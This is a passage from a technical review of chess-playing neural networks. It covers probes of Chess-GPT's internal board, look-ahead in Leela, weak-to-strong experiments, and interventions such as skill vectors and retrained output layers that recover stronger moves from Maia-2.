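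Badanin's 200-game matches included only ChessFormer 1500, the model that was not stronger than the players it learned from. They confirm that it is fairly weak but do not test the other two models' gains. Given the combined evidence on the ceiling, diversity is not needed to explain the result at 1500. As with the Maia bots, averaging adds strength, while imperfect training and the inability to calculate reduce it. The gain is much larger than the loss when the model learns from 1000-rated players, but the two may roughly cancel with 1500-rated players, as they seem to for Maia 1500.

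### Models trained on engine judgments

Networks that choose moves without search can play far above 1500 when they learn from better labels. DeepMind researchers trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on Stockfish's evaluations of individual moves. The network estimates the value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest value, so it looks only one move ahead. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess.

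This rating needs the same caution as ChessFormer's. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that the same network was rated only 2299 in a tournament against engines. It adds that researchers have measured the strength of such networks mostly in online blitz or against other programs, and that nobody has tested them at classical time controls. The 600-point gap between the network's two ratings is larger than the whole gain of ChessFormer 1000. Even the lower rating is about 800 points above any ChessFormer.

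According to Miłosz and colleagues, the strongest searchless network comes from the Leela Chess Zero project and uses the architecture of Monroe and colleagues. It learned to predict how often Leela's tree search visited each move in games Leela played against itself. A single pass through the network therefore reproduces much of what the search would have found.

These models show that a network can exceed 1500 by reading a position once, without calculating variations. They are a less direct test of ChessFormer, because they are larger and their teachers hardly ever blunder. Engine labels are also much more informative than human ones. A recorded human move shows which move one player chose, while an engine's evaluation of every legal move shows how good each one is, including the natural-looking blunders that weak players share. The gap between ChessFormer and the engine-trained networks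 therefore mainly reflects better labels, along with the effect of a larger network.

Training on game outcomes can improve such a network slightly beyond what it learned from its teacher's labels. Miłosz and colleagues continued training the Leela network through self-play, still without search, rewarding wins and penalizing it for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. After about two thousand steps, it solved 94.9% of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81% of mate-in-four puzzles, up from 77%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Unlike ChessFormer, this network learned from which moves won, so its improvement does not show what imitation alone can achieve.

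### Weak supervisors and chess puzzles

In 2023, before ChessFormer, researchers used chess puzzles to study the related question of whether a strong model can learn from a weak one without inheriting its mistakes. This work, known as weak-to-strong generalization, was meant as a small-scale version of a future problem in which people would have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite it as another case of models improving on their teachers.

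In these experiments, a small language model learned a task and labelled new examples, and a much larger pretrained model trained on those labels, errors included. The researchers measured how much of the gap the large model closed between the small model and a copy of the large one trained on correct answers. In the chess version, the task was to give the best move in a puzzle. The large model closed a good part of the gap when the model labelling its examples was nearly as capable as it was, but almost none when that model was far smaller. When the labels came from the same small model, larger models closed a smaller share of the gap.

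The experiments with weak teachers differ from ChessFormer in two ways. The large models had already seen chess games in pretraining, so the weak labels may have drawn out existing skill more than they taught new skill. ChessFormer started from random weights and learned chess only from players below the rating cap. Each student also learned from the labels of a single weak network, whereas ChessFormer could average over many players. A student that copies one weak network faithfully will reproduce its systematic errors, just as greedy play reproduces a blunder that most players share.

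Puzzles also measure a narrower skill than playing strength. In a control run, Miłosz and colleagues trained the Leela network on puzzles alone. It made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost about 260 rating points in play. A puzzle has one winning move and the solver knows it is there, while in most game positions nothing can be won at once and the player has to avoid giving something away. A model that solves more puzzles than its teacher may therefore play no better, and only results from games, like those of ChessFormer 1000, can show that it does.

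## Probes: what the models represent about the board and the players

Games show how well a network plays. To learn what it computes before it chooses a move, researchers can inspect its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Finding the board in the activations of a network like Maia would mean little, since Maia receives the position as input, but a transcript network has to work out the board from the moves.

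### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from the activations of a trained network. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) used probes to test whether Chess-GPT, a model trained on game transcripts, keeps track of the pieces.

Take the square f3. Karvonen ran the network on a recorded game and saved the activations of one layer at a given move, a list of 512 numbers. Replaying the game shows what really stood on f3, which is either nothing or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either side, so there are 13 possible answers. The probe multiplies the activations A by a table W of 512 × 13 weights, which gives 13 scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

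P = softmax(A · W)

Training adjusts the probe's weights, W, to raise the probability of the true answer across many positions, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Karvonen trained a separate probe for each square at each layer, using 10,000 games that the network had not trained on, and tested the probes on another 10,000.

The probe is deliberately simple. Each score is a weighted sum of the network's activations, which cannot replay a game. For example, "Nxe5" moves a knight to e5, but the square it leaves empty depends on the earlier moves. If a linear probe recovers the board accurately, the network must already have done most of the computation that turns moves into a position.

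A probe can score well even if the network has learned nothing. At least half the squares are empty at every point in a game, so a probe that always answers "empty" is right at least half the time. The activations of a network with random weights also retain some information about the input text. Karvonen therefore trained the same probes on untrained copies of each network. These probes show how accurate a probe can be using only the text and the usual placement of the pieces, and only accuracy above that level reflects the network's training.

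### The board inside Chess-GPT

Karvonen trained two versions of the model on 16 million Lichess games, one with 25 million parameters in 8 layers and one with 50 million in 16 layers. The smaller network chose a legal move 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Memorized games cannot explain this accuracy, because in a random sample of 100 games the model played, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

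| Network | Square contents, trained | Square contents, untrained | Rating group, trained | Rating group, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% | 90.5% | 69.3% |

An accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four positions, whereas 75% means 16 per position. Much of the untrained networks' accuracy comes from empty squares. Karvonen also calculated F1 scores, which combine how often the probe is right when it reports a piece with how many of the real pieces it finds. A perfect score is 1. The untrained networks scored 0.82 for empty squares but only 0.47 to 0.68 for the different pieces. Both trained networks scored at least 0.97 for every piece.

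Probes recover the board most accurately at layer 6 of the smaller network and layer 12 of the larger one, so the larger network takes twice as many layers to produce a slightly more accurate board. Karvonen points out that one might expect an efficient network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

### Estimating the players' ratings

Chess-GPT never received the players' ratings, but estimating their skill should help it predict their moves. Karvonen first trained a probe to estimate White's rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The gap is small partly because most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is usually close.

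Karvonen then gave the probe the easier task of telling players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% of the time on an untrained copy of it. The task excludes players rated in between, who are most of the players in the data. The result therefore shows that the network separates players who are far apart in skill, but not that it can estimate an individual's rating precisely.

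Probes recover the player's rating best at the last layer, and the board at an earlier one. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the player's rating, and that this estimate influences the choice of move at the end. It remains unexplained why rating probes also become more accurate in the deeper layers of untrained networks.

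The probe also supports the idea that a transcript can imply a weak player without stating a rating. Karvonen generated 4,000 games that opened with 20 random moves, and the probe classified 99.4% of them as played by low-rated players. The probe cannot show how much better the network would play if it inferred a stronger player, so Karvonen also used the difference between activations for high-rated and low-rated players as a "skill vector" to change the network's play.

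### Deleting a piece from the internal board

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves. Karvonen tested whether it does by editing that representation.

In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen first identified a piece the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2. The probe for c2 has a set of 512 weights that detects "my pawn". Karvonen scaled these weights and subtracted them from the network's activations at several layers, without changing the transcript. The network then produced five new moves at temperature 1. If it relies on its internal board, these moves should be legal in a position without the pawn.

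| Network | Internal board | Moves legal without the piece | Moves legal on the real board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | unchanged | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers | piece deleted | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | unchanged | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers | piece deleted | 90.4% | 81.8% |

Only about 41% of the unedited network's moves are legal on the board without the piece, because it usually tries to move the piece that Karvonen chose. Much of the rise to 92% could therefore come from the network no longer moving that piece. The last column gives stronger evidence. After the edit, the network sometimes moved another piece onto the square that the pawn still occupied on the real board, which is legal only if the pawn is gone. Since 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal without the piece and 85.4% were legal with it, at least 6.6% of its moves must have been legal only without it. The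 unedited network made almost no such moves.

In Karvonen's example, deleting the c2 pawn also made the other white pawns less distinct on the internal board. About 8% of the edited network's moves were illegal even on a board with the piece removed, although the unedited network almost never plays an illegal move. Choosing the strength of the edit separately for each position raised the share of legal moves to about 98%. That figure is an upper limit, because Karvonen searched for a strength at which the moves were legal.

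The result depends heavily on which layer is edited. When Karvonen edited only one layer of the smaller network, 7.7% of moves were legal with the edit at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the last. Editing the first layer is far worse than no edit at all, so changing the activations that early mostly disrupts the network. Editing the last layer gives about the same result as no edit, probably because the network has already used the board to choose its move by then.

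### Othello models and what a board representation implies

Karvonen adapted these methods from research on Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and turn over their opponent's. Li and colleagues had trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello games without giving it the board or the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong more than 20% of the time, while probes with an extra, non-linear layer had error rates as low as 1.7% to 4.6%.

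Nanda and co-workers later found that the network does represent the board linearly, but as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The player to move changes every turn, so a signal for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and no single weighted sum can convert it into a color. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, with the new labels, 64 linear probes read the whole board almost perfectly. Karvonen used the same labels for Chess-GPT, which required one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's.

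These Othello results came from computer-generated games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. The same techniques worked poorly on a model trained on 132,921 games between people. Karvonen suspected that this was too little data and used about 120 times as many games for chess. Chess-GPT's success fits that explanation, but other differences between the two games could also explain the result.

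The network trained on random games built an accurate representation of the board even though nobody in those games was trying to win, so a board representation implies little about skill. This also holds for chess, because Lichess does not accept illegal moves. An 800-rated player's games follow the rules as strictly as a grandmaster's, and a network has to track the pieces to predict either. Finding a board representation in a network trained on human games therefore isn't evidence that it can play better than the people it learned from.

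Chess-GPT doesn't seem to play better than the people it learned from. The larger version scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which Karvonen rates at about 1300, so the model would be rated around 1400. The average rating in its training games was 1690. The two ratings are on different scales, but Karvonen also describes the players in the data as stronger than the model.

Concepts such as threats and pins are more closely related to playing skill than piece positions are. *Playing Dumb* found that probes for 172 such concepts in Maia-2, which receives the board directly, were about 96% accurate at every rating condition.

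### Testing the board outside ordinary games

Karvonen's test games came from the same source as the training games, so a network might track the pieces well in them but fail to in positions that people rarely reach. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides a benchmark of 10 million games that tests how well different network designs track the board. Part of it uses random legal moves, which separates networks that have learned the rules from those that rely on how human games usually go.

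A more demanding approach is to look for sequences on which the network fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses these adversarial sequences to check whether a chess model's internal board is sound. Its linear probes were about as accurate as Karvonen's, and in some cases more accurate. High probe accuracy is therefore a starting point for this kind of test and cannot replace it.

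Chess-GPT's representation of the board is not perfect in ordinary play either. If the larger network makes an illegal move 0.2% of the time and its errors are independent, about 8% of its games will contain one within 40 moves. For the smaller network, the figure is 15%. Some of these errors may have other causes, such as a mistake in writing out the move.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Many chess moves are good only because of what follows them, and weak players often fail to look ahead. Finding that a network represents later positions would therefore be better evidence of playing skill than finding that it tracks the current board.

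The main evidence for look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, which did not learn from human games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network with 109 million parameters that learned to match the results of searches by an earlier Leela network. They tested it without search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. Even without search, it reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

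In one of the paper's example puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each square. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing moves to h4 until White's next turn.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations of one square at one layer from the changed version into the original. They chose changes that affected Leela strongly but a weaker Leela network only slightly, so that simple pattern recognition would mostly fail to detect them. They measured how much the patch lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

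Patching the square of the follow-up move, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average at layer 10, which would take a move from a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle, even the most influential lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

The network also appears to carry this information back to the first move. One of its 360 attention heads often links the follow-up square to the square of the first move. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than removing all 4,095 of the head's other links. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the follow-up square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5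 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to name the follow-up square. For each candidate square y it calculates

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first) + c

where h_y and h_first are the activations of the candidate square and the first move's square, and U, V and c are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of Leela.

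These figures come from 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, selected from a set of 900,000. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments show that Leela can look ahead along one line of play, but not how often it does so in ordinary positions.

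### Longer lines and overridden solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to sequences of five and seven moves, counting each player's move separately. Information about the seventh move was faint but stronger than in an untrained network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two almost equally good first moves. Disturbing the follow-up square of one line often made Leela favor the other, as expected if the network considers both. But Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

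A newer Leela network seems to assess candidate moves largely separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its computation into many small features and found the 100 that most affected each of the two leading moves. These sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network clearly preferred one move. One of their examples reproduces the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found. In another, the network gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 29%, but removing one of its own pawns raised this to 92%.

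The network can also find a solution through look-ahead and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They passed each layer's activations straight to the part that chooses the move, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the right move but the final output did not. The probe for the follow-up move was still up to 79% accurate on these puzzles, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved.

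Sandmann and colleagues traced many of these failures to a preference for safe moves in the late layers. Shifting the activations against that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of puzzles, the same shift raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures.

Leela still needs its late layers to play at full strength. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670. A preference that makes Leela miss some good sacrifices may therefore be sound in most games. These experiments show that a chess network can compute a better move than it plays, but Leela was not made to imitate a weak player, so its failures differ from those of a model whose skill is held back by conditioning.

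### The missing test on human-trained networks

None of this evidence shows that human-trained networks look ahead. Leela's training strongly favors look-ahead, because Leela learns to predict the result of a search through future positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles where Leela had found the correct move and then dropped it, and the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on that move. Look-ahead helps a network trained on human games predict moves only where the players calculated, and it can make the predictions worse where they overlooked something.

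No study seems to have repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on Maia or any other human-trained network. The closest is Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, which examines how the rating condition affects the computation inside Maia-3. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at rating conditions from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in a move's logit. The average depth of the computation is then

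depth = Σ ℓ · m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

where m_ℓ is the total effect of the heads in layer ℓ. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest rating conditions. It rose by about half a layer for similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Moves that the network found less likely at higher ratings also shifted deeper, so the effect does not simply reflect growing confidence in a good move.

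A deeper layer does not necessarily correspond to a more distant move, though Litman notes that human players also plan further ahead as they improve. If look-ahead caused the shift, it should be larger in longer puzzles. Measured against the network's best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping confidence intervals.

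Litman's explanation is that higher rating conditions bring more specialized heads into use. One of these heads links a valuable piece to the squares from which a knight could attack both it and another piece at once. A network can recognize such an attack from the arrangement of the pieces without representing the capture that follows. Jenner and colleagues give the same example of a simple rule that could be mistaken for look-ahead.

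Carlson's results with elite players suggest that Maia-3 has limited look-ahead, if any, but they provide little evidence about whether a network trained on weak players looks further ahead than those players do.

Like Leela, Maia-3 has separate activations for each square, and Monroe and colleagues designed it to score a move from the squares where the piece starts and lands, so researchers should be able to apply the same patching experiments with few changes. The most informative test would use a network of this design trained only on games by players below a low rating cap, and puzzles that those players usually fail. If activations on the follow-up squares affected the network's choice of move on these puzzles, it would be using information about later moves that its training players usually missed.

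## Interventions: changing a model's internal state to recover stronger moves

Chess-GPT plays far worse in games that begin with random moves. Karvonen had the 50-million-parameter version play 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting from the normal starting position, and 5,000 more in which the first 20 moves were random. With draws counted as half a win, the network scored 69.6% in the first set and 16.7% in the second. By the Elo formula, those scores put it 144 points above that Stockfish setting in the first set and 279 points below it in the second.

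Chess-GPT may play badly after senseless opening moves because the positions are unlike those it trained on. Or it may be able to play well in these positions but not do so, because it learned to predict what the players will do next, and a game that opens this way looks like one between weak players. To test the second explanation, Karvonen shifted the network's activations towards those it produces in games between strong players.

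### Computing a skill vector

Karvonen ran the network on 2,000 games by high-rated players and 2,000 by low-rated players and averaged its activations between turns 25 and 35 in each group. At each layer the activations are a list of 512 numbers, so the averages are too. The skill vector v is the high-rated average minus the low-rated one. If the seventh number averages 0.9 in the high-rated games and 0.4 in the low-rated ones, the seventh entry of v is 0.5. The intervention adds a multiple of this vector to the activations x:

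x′ = x + αv

With α = 0.1, the seventh number rises by 0.05. A positive α should make the network predict stronger players' moves, and a negative α should make it predict weaker players' moves.

Karvonen added the scaled vector to each layer's bias, a fixed list of numbers that the layer already adds to its output. The edit therefore needs no extra computation and applies to every character of the transcript. It worked at all stages of the game, although the vector came only from turns 25 to 35. The best setting for the larger network used α = 0.1 at five late layers, which adds up to roughly half the average difference between the two groups of games. A much larger edit made the network produce illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen required it to keep choosing legal moves more than 98% of the time.

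The rating probe has 512 weights for "high-rated" and 512 for "low-rated", and subtracting one set from the other gives a second version of the vector. This version worked less well. In the random-opening games, the larger network reached 42.2% with it, against 43.2% with the vector of averages, and the smaller network reached 24.7%, against 31.3%.

| Network | Start of game | Score, unedited | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
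|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters | normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In the random-opening games, the vector raised the larger network's rating by about 230 points and the smaller one's by 155. In games from the normal starting position, it raised them by only 23 and 36 points, respectively.

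### Playing down to the inferred players

In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024), Karvonen argues that a good predictor should continue a game that opens badly with legal but weak moves, since players who open that way are probably not skilled. On this account, the network plays weakly because it infers from the transcript that the players are weak. The rating probe's results fit this explanation, because it labelled 99.4% of the random-opening games as low-rated.

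The probe's classification is weak evidence by itself, because the probe can only label a player weak or strong and it learned to do so from ordinary games. The 99.4% would be more informative if compared with the share of ordinary mid-level games that the probe also labels low-rated.

The change in results is better evidence. The skill vector came entirely from ordinary games, so it could not have taught the network anything about strange positions and must have helped by changing how the network used what it already knew. The two networks' scores also support this. From the normal start, the larger network scored 20 percentage points higher than the smaller one, but after random openings they were within a point of each other, as we would expect if two networks of different strength were imitating the same weak player. Adding the vector brought back a gap of 12 points, and Karvonen suggests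 that the larger network gained more because it has more latent ability.

The same account explains why the vector did so little from the normal start. Chess-GPT's training players were stronger, on average, than the network, so an ordinary opening already implies players at least as good as the network. Since an implied player limits the network's play only if that player is weaker than the network can play, using the vector to imply stronger players leaves little room for improvement.

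### Other explanations for the gain

The vector restored only about half of what the larger network lost, 26.5 of 52.9 percentage points. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* does not settle why the rest was not recovered. The network may generalise poorly to unusual positions, or a better intervention might uncover more ability, since adding one fixed vector everywhere is a crude edit. The edit may also do some damage, since the 98% rule allows up to one illegal move in 50, while the unedited network makes about one in 500.

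Random openings can leave one side already winning, which pulls any player's score towards 50%. This cannot explain a fall to 16.7%, and it would affect the edited and unedited networks alike.

The choice of settings is a more serious concern for the small gains. Karvonen tried various layers and values of α and reported the best result for each case, which would inflate the gains. With 5,000 games on each side, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is nearly two points, so the 2.7-point gain from the normal start is only just outside it. The gains of 26.5 and 15.6 points after random openings are far too large for either effect to matter.

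Subtracting the vector is a weaker test than adding it, because many kinds of damage would worsen a network's play but damage would rarely improve it. Subtraction lowered the larger network's score from the normal start to 11.9%, as expected if the network now imitates weaker players, but damage could also explain the drop. A random vector of the same size would still be a useful control, because it would show how much of each change depends on the vector's direction.

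Finally, the vector could work partly by making predictions sharper. Strong players' moves are easier to predict, so a network set to predict strong players puts more probability on its first choice. If it samples its moves, it will blunder less often, much as it would at a lower temperature. Sharpening alone has no effect when a network always plays its top-ranked move, so comparing the edited and unedited networks this way would show whether the vector changes which move ranks first. Experiments on Maia-2 avoid the problem because they count only the top-ranked move.

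### A million positions where the rating decides the move

Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as an input, so an experimenter can change the ratings while keeping the position the same. *Playing Dumb*, by Jiao and colleagues at the University of Toronto, used this to study what a low rating does inside the network. A low rating might stop the network from working out facts that the good move depends on, such as that a bishop is under attack, or the network might work them out just as well but give them less influence on the move.

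The researchers took Lichess positions that already had Stockfish evaluations and ran Maia-2 on each one in all 11 rating categories, always giving both players the same category. They kept the 2.28 million transitional positions, in which Maia-2's first choice changes once as the rating rises, from a worse move to Stockfish's best move. Stockfish then analysed the move Maia-2 chose at the lowest rating, and they kept only the positions where that move cut the mover's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points.

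The final set has 1,147,280 positions. In each, Maia-2 blunders when its input describes players rated below 1100 and finds the best move when it describes players rated 2000 or above. The researchers used 70% of the positions for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing.

### Chess concepts at low and high rating conditions

The researchers wrote programs that check a position for 172 chess concepts, each answering yes or no from the board alone, without search. Of these concepts, 128 concern single squares, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e4 that the opponent attacks more times than the player defends it. The others cover dangers to kings and queens, forks, pins, open files and similar features. In 93.6% of the positions, Maia-2's low-rating move failed to handle at least one concept that its high-rating move handled.

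They then trained a linear probe for each concept at each rating condition, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept so that guessing would score 50%. Maia-2 has two transformer blocks, and the probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy for a given concept typically varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating conditions.

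Probes trained separately at each rating could reach similar accuracy even if the network represented the concepts differently at each one. To check this, Jiao and colleagues applied probes trained at one rating, unchanged, to activations from another. Probes trained at the highest rating were still 93.2% and 92.8% accurate on activations from the lowest. Their error rate rose from about 4% to about 7%, so the rating changes how the network represents these concepts, but not by much.

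This stability is partly built into Maia-2, because Tang and colleagues designed it so that the rating enters only after the convolutional layers have processed the board. The two transformer blocks that follow each add their result to the residual stream, a running total that carries the earlier board description forward. The probes would fail at low ratings only if these blocks erased information that was already there. All 172 concepts are visible on the board, so the convolutional layers may have computed many of them. Probing the output of those layers would show how much of the 96% was there before the rating had any effect.

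The probes show that the information is still readable just before the network chooses its move. When Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will leave a bishop to be captured, its activations indicate that the bishop is under attack. Maia-2 may need to represent such threats to predict what people overlook, but it would need to represent them anyway because it also learned from strong players who notice them.

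### Retraining the output layer

Probes alone cannot show that this information helps choose a move, so Jiao and colleagues tested whether the low-rating activations contain enough to pick the better move. They froze all of Maia-2 except its output layer, which converts the final 1,024 activations into a score for every move. This layer has 8.2% of the network's parameters and no separate rating input.

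For each concept, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Maia-2's original output layer on positions where that concept mattered. The target was always the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest rating condition, and the training used activations from all 11 rating conditions. Everything before the output layer stayed frozen, so the activations and the probe readings did not change. Of the 172 concepts, 71 had the required minimum of 500 suitable positions.

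The table gives the share of test positions in which the network's first choice was the best move. It also includes two experiments with single features of the activations, explained below.

| Rating condition | Original network | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
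| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Most of the gain came at low ratings, where there was the most room to improve. At ratings where the original network had not yet found the best move, the retrained layers lowered the blunder rate from 52.5% to 8.0% and the average loss of winning chances from 15.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The share of moves that failed to address the relevant threat or opportunity fell from 93.7% to 4.1%.

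A second run tested whether the retrained layers worked only because they had trained on low-rating activations and learned to correct them. In this run, each layer trained only on activations from the highest rating condition. It still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, and in every band it came within 2.9 percentage points of the version trained on all ratings. A layer fitted to expert activations therefore works on beginner activations without adjustment.

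### What the retrained layers can and cannot show

The 14.4% in the lowest band is a poor measure of how well Maia-2 usually imitates weak players. The researchers selected positions in which the network blunders at the lowest rating, so its accuracy at that rating is zero by definition. The band's other condition, ratings 1100 to 1199, must account for all of the 14.4%. If the two conditions count equally, accuracy at 1100 to 1199 is about 29%. The selection also favors any change to the network, since accuracy that starts at zero can only rise. Judging by the random features, this advantage is small, about two percentage points in the lowest band.

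Maia-2 already finds these moves with its original output layer when the rating is set to 2000 or above, again by definition. The experiment shows only that the activations produced at a low rating, which led the original network to blunder, still contain enough information for a new output layer to choose correctly.

The contribution of those activations to the correct choice is harder to judge, because the training positions contain a strong hint. Suppose the concept is an attacked piece on e4. Every training position then has such a piece, the best move always deals with the attack, and the low-rating move never does. A layer could do well by learning to favour moves that rescue or defend the piece on e4. It would not have to recognise that e4 matters, because the researchers had already established that when they chose the layer.

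The run on expert activations supports this reading. In the highest rating condition, the original output layer already chose the best move in every position, so training could only raise the probability of those moves. The retrained layer also raised accuracy on low-rating activations from 14% to 80%. The simplest explanation is that the original network ranked the right move just below the blunder, and a general shift towards dealing with the threat was enough to put it first. If so, the low-rating activations still hold the information, but the retrained layer doesn't have to find the threat for itself.

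Jiao and colleagues also tested whether retraining had produced a stronger output layer for all positions. They applied each retrained layer to positions selected for the other concepts. From the second rating band upwards, the layers did worse on those positions than the original network. They conclude that each layer learned to act on one concept, not to play better in general.

The same result makes the 82.8% weaker evidence about playing strength. None of the 71 layers would make Maia-2 a better player, because each one worsens its moves in positions where something else matters. To use them in a game, the program would have to identify the deciding concept before every move, which is a large part of playing well. Karvonen's experiment is more convincing here, because using one vector at every move of a game made the model win more games.

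The 172 concepts also cover only part of chess skill, because they all describe the position on the board and none requires working out a sequence of moves. A low rating condition might reduce any look-ahead the network does without affecting how it represents what is attacked. The researchers acknowledge this and name planning over several moves and long-term positional judgment as the next things to test. They also caution that their success in intervening at the output layer does not show that the original mechanism is there. They chose that layer for convenience, and the rating acts in the transformer blocks.

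### Amplifying single features

The second intervention works inside the network without changing its weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list with only a few active entries, then reconstructs the original list from it. The longer list tends to separate facts that are mixed together in the original activations, so single entries, called features, often correspond to something recognisable. For Maia-2, the autoencoder converted the 1,024 activations from the second transformer block's feed-forward layer into 16,384 features.

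Jiao and colleagues ranked the features by how well each distinguished positions with a given concept from positions without it. During prediction, they multiplied the top 1 to 20 features by a factor between 2 and 20, converted the result back into activations and ran the rest of the network. They used training positions to choose the number of features and the factor separately for each concept and rating condition.

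In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while the same procedure with randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%. The blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 32.1%, compared with 47.3% for random features. Amplifying a threat therefore affects the move much more than an arbitrary disturbance does, which is good evidence that these features help determine the move. As with the retrained layers, though, the researchers supplied the knowledge of which concept to amplify.

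Amplifying features alters the activations, so the probes might have read them differently afterwards. Average probe accuracy rose by 0.86 percentage points, just inside the one-point margin the researchers had set for treating accuracy before and after as equivalent. One would also expect a small rise from strengthening the features that signal a concept, so it does not weaken their argument.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) uses a control that is harder to beat than random features. It studies pins, in which a piece cannot leave its line without exposing its king, in DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations. A probe detected pins well, and pushing the activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluations. But the control, an equal push along the direction for a broader pattern (an enemy long-range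 piece lined up with the king), changed them more, even though the two directions were nearly at right angles. The pushes rarely changed the network's recommended move.

The Maia-2 intervention changed the model's moves and improved them, but it left open whether the network responds to the specific threat or to a general signal that something is under attack. A comparison with features of a related concept, such as a threat to a neighbouring square, would show which.

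### Where a low rating takes effect

Jiao and colleagues compare two accounts, less knowledge and different use of the same knowledge, which are harder to separate inside a network than in principle. A layer that gives less weight to a threat also passes less information about it to the next layer, which changes what that next layer computes. *Playing Dumb* concludes that its results mainly support the second account but do not rule out other mechanisms.

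Maia-3 is a useful comparison because it receives the rating together with the description of the 64 squares at the start, so every layer can respond to it. Litman measured how much each attention head contributes to a move at different ratings. For knight forks, one head in an early layer contributes about the same at every rating. Two heads in later layers contribute four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700, and at 2500 they account for 30% of the total effect of all the heads. Litman suggests that the early head finds pieces worth attacking, and that the later two are among the specialised heads that come into use at higher ratings.

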